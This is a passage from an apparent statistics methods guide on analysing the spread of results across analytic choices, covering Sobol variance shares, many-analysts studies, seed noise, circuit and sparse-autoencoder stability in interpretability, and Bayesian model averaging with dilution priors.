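Now suppose the analyst decides zero ablation was a bad idea and removes it. The four remaining estimates are 12, 16, 18 and 22, with a variance of 13. Ablation explains 9 of this, the metric explains 4, and their interaction explains none. The metric's first-order share has risen from 2% to 31%, even though the metrics themselves are the same.

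Sobol indices depend on the distribution of the inputs. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) shows that one function has a separate variance decomposition for every distribution of its inputs. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, cite earlier work in which changing the distributions changed the inputs' importance ranking. In a grid of specifications, the list of options determines the distribution, so an analyst could make sample size look like the most important choice by including a specification with only five sentences.

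When Rewolinski and colleagues fixed the regression model in the hurricane grid, the new ranking of the other six choices by first-order variance had an average correlation of only 0.29 with the old ranking. For total variance, the correlation was 0.66. A claim such as "the metric matters more than the ablation" therefore needs to be reported with the list of options.

Shares are also averages, so they can hide a rare but serious problem. Rewolinski and colleagues constructed a grid of 4,096 specifications from twelve yes-or-no choices. One choice lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points, but only in the 32 specifications where six other choices each have a particular setting. That choice has the smallest total share of the twelve, but it ranks first when the choices are ordered by the largest change they can cause.

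### Missing combinations and nested choices

All of these calculations are simplest when every combination of options has a result. Suppose the specification with mean ablation and the logit difference crashes, so that the 12 is missing from the original table. The average for the logit difference rises from 21 to 25.5, because its lowest value has gone. The difference between the metrics is now partly a difference between ablations, and the order in which the analyst adds the choices determines which of them gets the credit:

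| First choice to enter | Share for ablation | Share for metric |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 42% | 14% |
| Metric | 27% | 28% |

The interaction explains the remaining 45% in either order. In the complete grid, the metric's main effect explained 2% in both orders. Shapley attribution avoids choosing an order, but the missing specification still raises the metric's share from 23% to 43%. The analyst can rerun the missing specification, restrict the analysis to options with complete results, or report both orders. Mahale's grid has this problem on a large scale, because far more specifications failed with some metrics than with others.

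Some gaps are unavoidable because one choice exists only under certain options of another. The type of corrupted sentence, for example, is *nested* within the ablation method, since zero ablation doesn't use a corrupted sentence. Rewolinski and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **One choice determines another.** In the British survey, the measure of well-being determined whether the teenager or the parent had answered. Nobody can vary the two separately, so they get a single share.
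- **A choice applies only to some specifications.** The analyst calculates its importance where it applies, and reports how much of the grid that is. In Linde and colleagues' study of politicians, the learning rate applied only to the fine-tuned transformers, which were 30% of the grid. Including the rest would make it look less important than it is for transformers.
- **An option is available only in some branches.** A researcher can control for parental income in a sample of minors, for instance, but not in a sample that also includes adults. Rewolinski and colleagues fill each gap with the average of the closest matching specifications, so the variances add up only approximately.

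A simple alternative for corruption and ablation is to merge them into one choice, which would have 22 options in Mahale's grid. The merged choice's share of the variation is well defined, but it can't show how much comes from corruption alone.

### When the result is a category

The same method works for claims such as "head 9.6 is detected". Code a detection as 1 and a failure as 0. If a proportion p of the specifications detect the head, the variance is p(1 − p). Two random draws, with the same specification allowed twice, disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice the variance. If there are more than two claims, the probability of disagreement is

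G = Σ p_c(1 − p_c)

where p_c is the proportion supporting claim c. This is the sum of the variances of one yes-or-no variable per claim. Dividing up the flip rate is therefore the same as dividing up a variance. If both draws must use the same option of a choice, the flip rate falls, on average over the options, by that choice's first-order share.

For Zhang and Nanda's twelve verdicts on head 9.6, G = 2 × 5/12 × 7/12 = 0.49. The flip rate is 0 among the six specifications that corrupt the second "John", which never detect the head, and 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.28 among the six that corrupt the other two names. The average is 0.14, so fixing the corrupted words removes 71% of the disagreement. The same calculation gives the other shares:

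| Choice | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| Which words to corrupt | 71% | 86% |
| Metric | 6% | 23% |
| Other name or noise | 3% | 17% |

The metric and the method of corruption affect the result mostly through interactions, and both matter in only one situation. When the other two names are replaced by strangers' names, the probability metric misses head 9.6, but the head would be detected if either the metric or the method of corruption were changed.

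The rule is exact only when the same specification can be drawn twice. Mahale's flip rate always compares two different specifications, which makes little difference in a grid of thousands but can matter in a small one. For head 9.6, fixing the metric raises Mahale's flip rate from 0.53 to 0.61, because two different specifications that share a metric must differ in the words or the method. In unbalanced grids, Mahale's flip rate also gives large groups extra weight, because it counts every pair equally.

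### Thirteen control variables

Epidemiologists call the spread of results across models the *vibration of effects*. *Assessment of vibration of effects due to model specification* (Patel, Burford and Ioannidis, 2015) examined how 417 clinical, environmental and physiological variables relate to mortality in an American health survey. Including or leaving out each of 13 control variables gives 2¹³ = 8,192 models for each of the 417 variables, or about 3.4 million in total.

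For 31% of the variables, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the estimates were on opposite sides of zero. Patel and colleagues call this a *Janus effect*, after the two-faced Roman god. For example, one form of vitamin E appeared to raise the risk of death in some models and lower it in others. A single unusual model can't produce a Janus effect, because at least 1% of the estimates, or about 82, must fall on each side of zero. But many of the 8,192 sets of controls may be hard to defend, and a Janus effect doesn't show that the defensible sets give estimates with opposite signs.

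*Examining the robustness of observational associations to model, measurement and sampling uncertainty* (Klau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the same survey and also simulates realistic measurement error. It summarises the spread of the hazard ratios, which compare the death rates of two groups, by dividing their 99th percentile by their 1st. For three of the four variables presented in detail, measurement error changed the results more than the choice of controls did. A variance decomposition over a grid that varied only the controls would have missed this.

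The ratio also doesn't show which controls are responsible. *Leveraging vibration of effects analysis for robust discovery* presents a tool that fits millions of models and searches for the control variables behind conflicting results. Each control is either included or left out, so the grid is balanced, and an analyst could also calculate first-order and total shares directly.

### Seventy-three teams, one hypothesis

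Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same international survey data and let them choose how to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of the teams' 1,253 estimates, about a quarter were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant.

Breznau and colleagues tried to predict the estimates from 107 coded decisions and team characteristics. Decisions about research design explained 2.6% of the variance. The researchers' characteristics, such as their expertise and beliefs about immigration, explained at most 1.2%, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Even the variance between teams was 82.4% unexplained.

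The teams' analytic decisions must account for almost all of the differences between their results, because the same code run on the same data gives the same estimate, apart from any random steps. But Breznau and colleagues couldn't predict the results from their list of decisions. They had to leave out 59 decisions that only one or two teams had made. They also had too few teams to study many interactions. The 107 variables form 5,565 pairs, of which 2,637 were usable, and no regression could include more than seven of them at once.

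In *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues (2025), including Breznau, attribute most of the variation in results to interactions between analytic choices. They built a grid of 2.7 million possible models from 14 of the choices and estimated Sobol indices from a sample of about 8,000 models. The choices of country and outcome measure alone accounted for about 23% and 7% of the variance, respectively, and interactions accounted for the other 70%. Interactions within four pairs of choices explained 18% of the variance, and interactions among three or more choices explained the remaining 52%.

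That 52% comes from subtraction, so it may include many small pairwise interactions. The grid also contains combinations that no team used, and its estimates range from −2 to 4, compared with −0.57 to 1.30 for the teams. Interactions also can't be the whole explanation, because main effects explained 30% of the variance in this grid, while all the coded design decisions together explained only 2.6% among the teams. In a smaller simulation of 2,304 models by Breznau and colleagues, 23 decisions explained just over 16%.

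Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could use different measures of immigration and six measures of policy support, covering areas as different as pensions, housing and unemployment. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully, but reply that they were studying a common situation in social science, where researchers have a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

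Engzell's objection makes the spread less alarming, since immigration need not affect support for pensions and support for housing equally. But it doesn't explain why the coded decisions predicted so little. Those decisions included the survey question and the measure of immigration, so if either had shifted the estimates strongly and consistently, the regressions should have shown it.

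## How much of the spread comes from seeds and samples?

Repeating each specification with new seeds lets researchers distinguish random error from interactions between choices. Many grids list the seed as one more choice, but there is no substantive reason to prefer one seed over another. It therefore helps to separate the variation due to seeds from the variation due to choices that people could argue about.

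### What a seed can change

"Stable across seeds" can mean several things, because a seed can control different steps:

| What varies | What stays fixed | How to reduce the variation |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | Network and tool | Use more prompts |
| Random corruption, such as noise added to a name | Network, tool and prompts | Use more prompts, or several noise draws per prompt |
| The tool's initial weights or the order of its training data | Network | Train the tool several times |
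| The order of arithmetic on the hardware | Everything else | Rarely worth the effort |
| The network's initial weights or the order of its training data | Architecture and training method | Train several networks |

The first four rows are sources of noise in measuring one fixed network. If the question is what head 9.6 does in OpenAI's released GPT-2 small, a different sample of sentences gives another estimate of the same quantity, and a different sparse autoencoder or probe is another way to measure the same network.

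Retraining the network changes the question to what networks trained in this way tend to learn. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so in a second GPT-2 small, "Mary" might be copied by head 10.3 or by no single head.

Hardware can affect results because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place, and a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time. In a single run of a trained network, this matters only when a result lies almost exactly on a threshold. But during training, tiny differences can grow over many steps, so the same seed doesn't always produce the same network or tool.

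One seed can also control two steps. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed set both the initial weights of the sparse autoencoders and the text samples for training and evaluation. The training runs gave similar results with two seeds. If the results had differed, it would have been impossible to tell whether the initial weights or the text samples were responsible.

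### Running every specification on the same seeds

To separate seeds from choices, the analyst runs every specification on the same R seeds. Here are invented effects of head 9.6 under three ablations, where each seed draws a different sample of sentences:

| Ablation | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
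| Resample | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The analysis of variance applies here too, with seeds in place of a second choice:

estimate_sr = μ + a_s + u_r + e_sr

Here a_s is the main effect of specification s, and u_r is how far seed r shifts all the specifications together. The interaction e_sr is the additional shift seed r causes in specification s in particular. For zero ablation with seed 1, the decomposition is 0.32 = 0.30 + 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.02.

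Most of the variation between seeds in this table is a shared shift. Seed 2 happened to draw sentences on which the head matters more, which raised all three estimates. Such a shift moves the whole curve without changing its shape, so it cancels when the analyst compares specifications. The estimate from zero ablation exceeds the one from resample ablation by 0.23, 0.20 and 0.17 under the three seeds. The average difference is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.02. If each ablation had used its own three samples, the standard error would have been about 0.08.

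Sharing samples doesn't help estimate the height of the curve in the same way. With three shared samples, the overall average of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.06. Nine separate samples would have reduced it to about 0.03, because they contain three times as many sentences.

### Subtracting the noise

Averaging a specification over its R seeds gives μ + a_s + ū + ē_s, where the bars mark averages over seeds. The term ū is the same for every specification, so it adds nothing to the differences between them. The term ē_s averages R independent interactions, each with variance σ_e², so its own variance is σ_e²/R. The variance of the averages across specifications is therefore

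Var(averages) = σ_a² + σ_e²/R

and the part due to analytic choices is

σ_a² = Var(averages) − σ_e²/R

For example, suppose a grid's averages over five seeds have a variance of 0.040, and the interaction variance is 0.100. The noise left in the averages is 0.100/5 = 0.020, so the choices account for 0.040 − 0.020 = 0.020. A curve drawn from a single seed would show a variance of 0.020 + 0.100 = 0.120, six times the variance due to the choices.

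The order of the specifications on such a curve would mean little. Two one-seed curves from this grid with different seeds would have a correlation of only 0.020/0.120 ≈ 0.17, so a specification at the top of one could easily be in the middle of the other. With five-seed averages, the correlation rises to 0.5.

The analyst estimates σ_e² by summing the squared interactions and dividing by (S − 1)(R − 1), where S is the number of specifications. In the table of ablations, every interaction is 0.02 or −0.01, and the estimate is 0.0018/4 = 0.00045.

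Subtracting the ordinary variance across seeds is a common mistake, because that variance also includes the shared shifts. If the shifts in the larger example had a variance of 0.300, the results of a single specification would have a variance of 0.400 across seeds. Subtracting 0.400/5 = 0.080 from 0.040 would give a negative variance. Subtracting the ordinary variance is correct only if every specification has its own seeds, because the shifts then no longer cancel. The correct formula can also give a slightly negative number by chance when the choices hardly matter, and the usual practice is then to report zero.

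Fixing the seed in a grid doesn't measure this noise either. In Mahale's grid of circuits, where the seed selects the prompts, fixing it lowers the flip rate by just 0.0009, but that figure reflects only the shared shifts. Measuring the interaction requires comparing the same specification under different seeds.

When the seed only selects prompts, resampling the saved effects gives both kinds of variation without any new runs.

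### More data removes only part of the spread

According to the formula, sampling noise should shrink as the sample grows, but differences due to analysis choices should remain. Klau, Schönbrodt and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Comparing the vibration of effects*, using an online personality survey. They had 84,045 participants after excluding people with missing answers. One question they examined was whether neuroticism is related to being in a relationship.

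To measure sampling variation, they drew 1,000 random halves of the data and ran one regression on each. Using halves doesn't exaggerate the noise, because each half is drawn without replacement, so an average varies between halves about as much as it would between fresh samples of the full size. To measure the effect of analytic choices, they combined 1,024 sets of control variables with 384 ways of preparing the data, which gave 294,912 feasible specifications. They summarised each spread by dividing the 99th percentile of the odds ratios by the 1st, so a value of 1 means no variation.

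With 500 people, sampling gave a ratio of 1.81, higher than the ratio for analytic choices. With 5,000 people, the two ratios were nearly equal, at 1.17 for sampling and 1.18 for choices. With 50,000, the sampling ratio fell to 1.05, but the ratio for choices stayed between 1.13 and 1.15. Even in the full dataset, some sets of control variables gave a significantly positive association and others a significantly negative one.

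Klau and colleagues' earlier study of mortality found the same pattern in simulated data. With 200,000 simulated people, the ratio for sampling was close to 1, while the ratio for the choice of control variables was still about 1.1 or more for all four variables that the study presented in detail.

Both studies vary one source at a time and hold the others at a "favourite" setting. The sampling figure therefore describes the noise of one regression, and a different favourite could be noisier. The design also can't measure interactions between samples and specifications. Running every specification on the same half-samples would measure them, but there are hundreds of thousands of specifications, so the analyst would probably have to use a random subset of them.

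Prompts are much easier to obtain than participants, so in interpretability this noise is often a matter of budget.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues measured how much this noise affects circuits. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one fine-tuned to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and "Greater-Than", in which the model has to continue a prompt with a later year than the one in the prompt.

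They first measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, a *coefficient of variation* of about 0.5. Researchers usually replace this slow calculation with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the connections from the network's gradients. The coefficient of variation for these estimates was often above 1.

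The coefficient of variation measures how much an effect differs from one prompt to the next. A value of 0.5 isn't alarming in itself, because the average over 100 independent prompts would have a standard error of only 5% of the mean. With a value of 1, the standard error would be 10%. Circuits can be much less stable than these averages, because the algorithm has to include or exclude each connection, and a small change in a connection's score can move it across the threshold.

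To see how much the circuits changed, Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times and reran the whole discovery procedure each time. They compared the circuits by *Jaccard overlap*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The mean overlap between pairs was 0.561, averaged over these combinations:

| Model | Greater-Than | Indirect object | Subject–verb agreement |
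|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not reported | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The perfect score belongs to a circuit with a single connection. Without it, the average falls to 0.50.

Circuits were more stable when the prompts changed in ways other than resampling. Across the five combinations for Greater-Than and indirect objects, the mean overlap was 0.43 with resampled prompts, 0.75 with fresh datasets from the same generator, and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

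This order is surprising, because resampling is supposed to imitate fresh samples of the same size. The circuits' accuracy also differed: for indirect objects, Llama-3.2-1B's circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling experiment, but only 15% with fresh datasets. The experiments therefore probably differed in more than the sampling method, perhaps in dataset size, and 0.561 may overstate how much circuits would vary between fresh samples.

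### Are choices worse than samples?

Méloux and colleagues also changed the method while keeping the data fixed. For each task, they ran seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each resulting circuit with a "median" circuit computed from all seven. On the indirect-object task, a configuration that averaged the gradients in a simpler way had an overlap of only 0.071. On Greater-Than, the lowest overlap was 0.086, for a configuration that combined scores by their median instead of their sum and patched in corrupted activations instead of averages.

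The overlaps of 0.071 and 0.086 are the lowest values for one model on two of the tasks, while 0.56 is an average over many pairs, three models and three tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that analytic choices reduce overlap far more than sampling does. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the seven overlaps with the median circuit average 0.41 on Greater-Than, 0.41 on indirect objects and 0.75 on subject–verb agreement, counting circuits that coincide with the median as 1. The corresponding averages between resampled circuits are 0.33, 0.34 and 0.69. These averages don't show which source of spread is larger either, because overlap with a median circuit tends to be higher than overlap between pairs.

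Jaccard overlap also depends heavily on circuit size. The value of 0.071 is 1/14, from circuits of nine and six connections that share one connection. For the ordinary Llama-3.2-1B, one configuration found 448 connections for indirect objects, while the median circuit had seven. The larger circuit contained all seven, but the overlap was only 7/448, or 0.016.

For a fair comparison, the researcher would use the crossed design and run all seven configurations on the same 100 resamples at a fixed circuit size. She could then compare the average overlap between circuits found on two resamples under one configuration with the average overlap between circuits found under two configurations on the same resample.

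Random corruption needs similar care because it has both a seed and a strength. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent each word in GPT-2 small, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits changed with the strength and was most variable, relative to its mean, at about 0.2. Strength is an analytic choice because changing it changes the corrupted input and so the estimand, whereas drawing new noise at the same strength gives another estimate of the same effect.

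### Is an overlap of 0.8 a good standard?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. In their results, only the circuit with one connection passes.

The standard is very strict for small circuits. Two circuits of k connections that differ by a single swap have an overlap of (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is 0.71 for six connections, 0.80 for nine and 0.99 for 200. The standard is too lenient for very large circuits, because two random selections of 90% of a network's connections have an overlap of about 0.82. It would help to also report the overlap expected between random circuits of the same size.

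Stability doesn't imply accuracy either. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits for subject–verb agreement had a mean overlap of 0.80 across fresh datasets, yet they gave a different answer from the full model on 77% of prompts. A stable circuit also isn't necessarily unique. Méloux and colleagues had earlier found many perfect circuits in tiny networks, and an algorithm that always picked the same one in a given network would have a mean overlap of 1.00.

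Low overlap between circuits can also be harmless, however. When Makou and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on new prompts in their copying task, the circuits differed in structure but carried out the same computation. In four of the five models, a core of connections common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping only the connections that appear in most runs.

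A majority rule is a sensible way to remove accidental connections, but it can fail when a network has two interchangeable routes. If each run picks one of them at random, each route appears in about half the runs, and the rule may drop both. The researcher should therefore test the combined circuit on new prompts.

The 0.8 standard makes most sense as a check on whether the sample of prompts was large enough. A circuit that fails it might pass with ten times as many prompts. If it still fails, the algorithm is probably selecting among connections with nearly equal scores.

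### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Using more prompts in the final experiment does not remove the noise from training an interpretability tool. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, but with different initial weights. An autoencoder has an encoder, which detects each feature, and a decoder, which writes it back into the activations. The features come in no particular order, so they matched each one to a partner in the other run. They called a feature shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

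By this definition, two runs on Pythia-160m shared 42% of their features, and two runs on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, shared 30%. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160m, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no partner in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest partner in the other run responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. Someone who trained only the second autoencoder might have concluded that the network lacks the first feature.

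Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. That was enough runs to estimate how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%. Longer training reduced the second group, but only to about 8% after ten billion words and word pieces, so unfinished training doesn't fully explain the instability.

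The number of unstable features depended heavily on the autoencoder's design. These were TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k strongest features at each position in the text. An older design, which penalises activity instead of limiting it, had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. So the effect of the seed depends on which design the analyst chooses, and the results of a seed study on one type of autoencoder don't carry over to another.

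Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. This can happen because different sets of directions can describe the same region, just as two diagonal axes describe every position on a map as well as north–south and east–west axes do. In a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, the researchers placed 20 of the features in one plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time.

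They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature. Where it does, different seeds give the same region but different axes, so a claim about the region can be reliable when a claim about a single feature isn't. Unstable features also matter less to the network's predictions. Removing them did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

### Comparing the percentages

The successor study, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), used three runs for each of three values of k. The share of stable features fell from 64% to 56% and then to 3% as k rose from 64 to 256. At k = 256, most features hardly ever activated, but even among the rest, only about 16% were stable.

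These studies count different things:

| Study | Network | What counts as reproducible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, k = 64 | Decoder matches in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, k = 64 | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 64% |
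| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, k = 256 | Decoder matches in both of two other runs | 3% |

Requiring a match in more runs lowers the share of features that count as matched, and ignoring the encoder raises it. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports three measures: the average similarity to the best match, the fraction of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, and a stricter fraction that counts only features on which the encoder and decoder agree. Allowing two features to have the same partner matters less. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the set of matched features hardly changed.

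All three studies in the table also gave every run the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the runs easier to match. Autoencoders that two research groups train separately would therefore probably match less well than the percentages indicate.

Training several autoencoders takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict from one run which features would reappear. They combined six simple statistics, such as how often a feature activates. The prediction ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor was how closely a feature's neighbours crowd around it. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. The prediction worked almost as well on larger Pythia models, but on GPT-2 small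 it did worse than guessing until they rescaled the statistics for that model. Flagging doubtful features this way takes little compute, but it can't supply the seed variance that the correction needs.

To estimate that variance, the researcher has to run the grid on several autoencoders and record a quantity that is defined for all of them, such as the effect of removing the feature that best detects names. The effect of "feature 4,012" can't be compared this way, because feature numbers don't correspond between training runs.

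### Networks with different seeds

The same labeling problem arises when the network is retrained, so a study of several networks can't simply average the effect of head 9.6. It could instead choose the three most important heads in each network using one set of sentences, then measure how far the logit difference falls on other sentences when those heads are ablated.

The number of networks then limits the precision. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across sentences and 0.2 across networks. Testing one network on 500 independent sentences gives a standard error of 0.5/√500 ≈ 0.02 for that network, but √(0.2² + 0.5²/500) ≈ 0.20 when the result is used as an estimate for all networks trained in the same way. More sentences would barely reduce this second error. Spreading the 500 sentences over five networks, 100 for each, lowers it to √(0.2²/5 + 0.5²/500) ≈ 0.09.

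A sign-flip test of such a claim has to flip the signs of all of a network's results together. As with templates, a two-sided p-value below 0.05 then requires at least six networks, no matter how many specifications and prompts the researcher runs on each.

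## When can Bayesian model averaging combine the specifications?

After averaging out the noise from random seeds, an analyst still has one estimate per specification and may want to combine them into a single number. An ordinary average weights every specification equally, however badly it fits the data. *Bayesian model averaging* instead weights each specification by its probability given the data. This works when the specifications are competing statistical models of the same observations, but most choices in interpretability don't produce such specifications.

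### How the weights work

Suppose there are K statistical models, M₁ to M_K, such as regressions with different control variables. The analyst gives each a prior probability p(M_k). After observing the data y, its probability is

p(M_k | y) = p(y | M_k) p(M_k) / Σ p(y | M_j) p(M_j)

where the sum runs over all K models. The term p(y | M_k) is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the data under the model, averaged over the parameter values its prior allows. The averaged posterior for a quantity Δ is

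p(Δ | y) = Σ p(Δ | M_k, y) p(M_k | y)

Marginal likelihoods can be hard to compute, so analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + q ln n

Here L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, q is its number of parameters and n is the number of observations. If the prior probabilities are equal, each weight is approximately proportional to exp(−BIC/2).

For example, a researcher has saved head 9.6's effect on 500 sentences, and asks how much larger it is when "Mary" comes before "John". She fits three regressions with different controls. These are invented results:

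| Regression | Estimate | BIC above the lowest | exp(−difference/2) | Weight | Weight with B entered twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.16 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 (both copies) |
| C | 0.30 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The weighted average is 0.12, compared with 0.19 for the ordinary average. If each regression has a standard error of 0.04, the averaged posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.06, because it also includes the differences between the regressions' estimates.

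### Duplicates and dilution priors

The last column shows that near-duplicates are a problem here too. A second copy of regression B contains no new information, yet it lowers A's weight from 0.71 to 0.56. This happens because equal prior probabilities give B's method twice the prior weight of A's.

*Dilution priors* divide prior probability first among groups of similar models, then among the models within each group. In *Dilution Priors*, George (2010) gives the example of several nearly identical predictors and one that is unrelated to them. With ten predictors there are 1,024 possible regressions, and equal priors give the regression containing only the unrelated predictor a probability of 1/1,024. But regressions that differ only in which of the near-identical predictors they include are nearly the same, so there are four distinct groups, defined by whether a regression includes the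 unrelated predictor and whether it includes any of the others. A dilution prior gives each group a probability of 1/4.

George suggests three ways to build such a prior:

- Generate random outcome data many times and record which regression of a given size fits best each time. Regressions with many close neighbours win less often.
- Multiply a regression's prior by the determinant of its predictors' correlation matrix. For two predictors with a correlation of 0.9, this is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.
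- Make each model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get 1/3 each, but if two of them become identical, the priors move to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The distance method corrects only partly for the second copy of B. If A, B and C are equally far apart, the method gives A and C priors of 0.3 each and the two copies of B a combined prior of 0.4. A's posterior weight is then 0.65. Splitting B's original prior of one third between its copies would return A's posterior weight to 0.71.

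The choice of prior can also affect which variables appear important. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes a comparison by Moser and Hofmarcher of three priors, two of them dilution priors. All three predicted about equally well but gave very different probabilities that particular variables belonged in the model.

### A specification curve with Bayesian weights

Semken and Rossell proposed *Bayesian Specification Curve Analysis* in their 2022 reanalysis of the surveys of teenagers and technology. It plots the estimates from the most probable regressions, with each regression's probability underneath and the averaged posterior at the side. It averages over the choice of control variables and over whether the effect differs between subgroups, but keeps a separate estimate for each pair of treatment and outcome. The weights come from an extended version of the BIC, which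 adds a further penalty when there are many possible variables.

One simulation, with 1,000 observations, compared Bayesian model averaging with the ordinary specification curve. A treatment x has no effect on the outcome y once a control z is held fixed, but z is correlated with x and does affect y. The curve's two specifications give an estimate close to 0 when z is included and close to 1 when it is omitted, because the estimate for x then includes the effect of z. Their median is about 0.5, and more data would not change it. Across 100 simulated datasets, the median had a bias of 0.498, and the joint test rejected the null hypothesis of no effect every time. Model averaging had a bias of −0.001 and produced no false positives.

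Model averaging does so well because leaving out z doubles the unexplained variance. That raises the ordinary BIC by about 1,000 × ln 2 − ln 1,000 ≈ 686, so specifications without z get almost no weight. The method's perfect record is also due to its strict rule of reporting an effect only if the posterior probability of one exceeds 0.95. With the ordinary BIC and equal priors, an estimate would have to be about 3.6 standard errors from zero to meet that threshold, so small real effects would be harder to detect than with a conventional test.

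### Should z have been optional?

Simonsohn and colleagues could reply, as before, that a specification that leaves out a known confounder is invalid and so doesn't belong on the curve. The curve would then contain only the correct estimate.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) gives a real example, in which estimates of a job-training programme's effect on earnings ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. The conflicting signs came from specifications that left out participants' earlier earnings, and Okubo found no causal account of who joined the programme that would justify leaving them out. The regressions that treated earlier earnings as a confounder gave estimated gains close to $1,000.

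The reply works only if the analyst knows that z is a confounder, which model averaging can't establish. Semken and Rossell's simulation draws x first, then draws z from a distribution centred on x. If we take that order as causal, x raises z and z raises y. The total effect of x on y is then 1, and the specification without z estimates it correctly. If z came first and influenced x, the true effect would be 0. Both versions can produce the same distribution of data, and model averaging includes z in both.

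An association between z and the outcome is therefore not enough to justify controlling for z. As Okubo argues, the choice requires a causal claim, which the data alone don't supply. An analyst who has good reason to include a control can set its prior inclusion probability to 1, as Semken and Rossell suggest.

Model averaging can also drop a needed control. Suppose x and z each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose also that z has an effect of 0.1 on y, whose errors have a variance of 1. With 1,000 observations, including z usually improves the fit by less than the BIC penalty of 6.9, so among regressions that contain x, the one without z usually gets most of the weight. Its estimate for x is off by 0.09, or nearly three standard errors. *A generalized double robust Bayesian model averaging approach to causal effect estimation* (2020) lists ordinary model averaging among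 the methods that can perform poorly for causal questions.

One remedy is to fit a second model that predicts the treatment, and give variables that help predict it a higher prior probability of entering the outcome model. This makes it less likely that a confounder is left out, but it would also raise the prior probability of including a variable on the causal path between treatment and outcome. *Bayesian Nonparametric Adjustment of Confounding* (2022) extends this approach to more flexible models.

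### What the models must have in common

All the models must assign a probability to the same data. If one regression uses 500 sentences and another uses 400 of them, the second will often have a much lower BIC just because it is fitted to fewer observations. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, each sentence adds about 2.8 to −2 ln L, so dropping 100 sentences lowers the BIC by about 280.

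A change of units alone is enough to invalidate the comparison. Converting 500 effects from fractions to percentages spreads each effect's probability over a range 100 times as wide, which raises −2 ln L by 2 × 500 × ln 100 ≈ 4,600.

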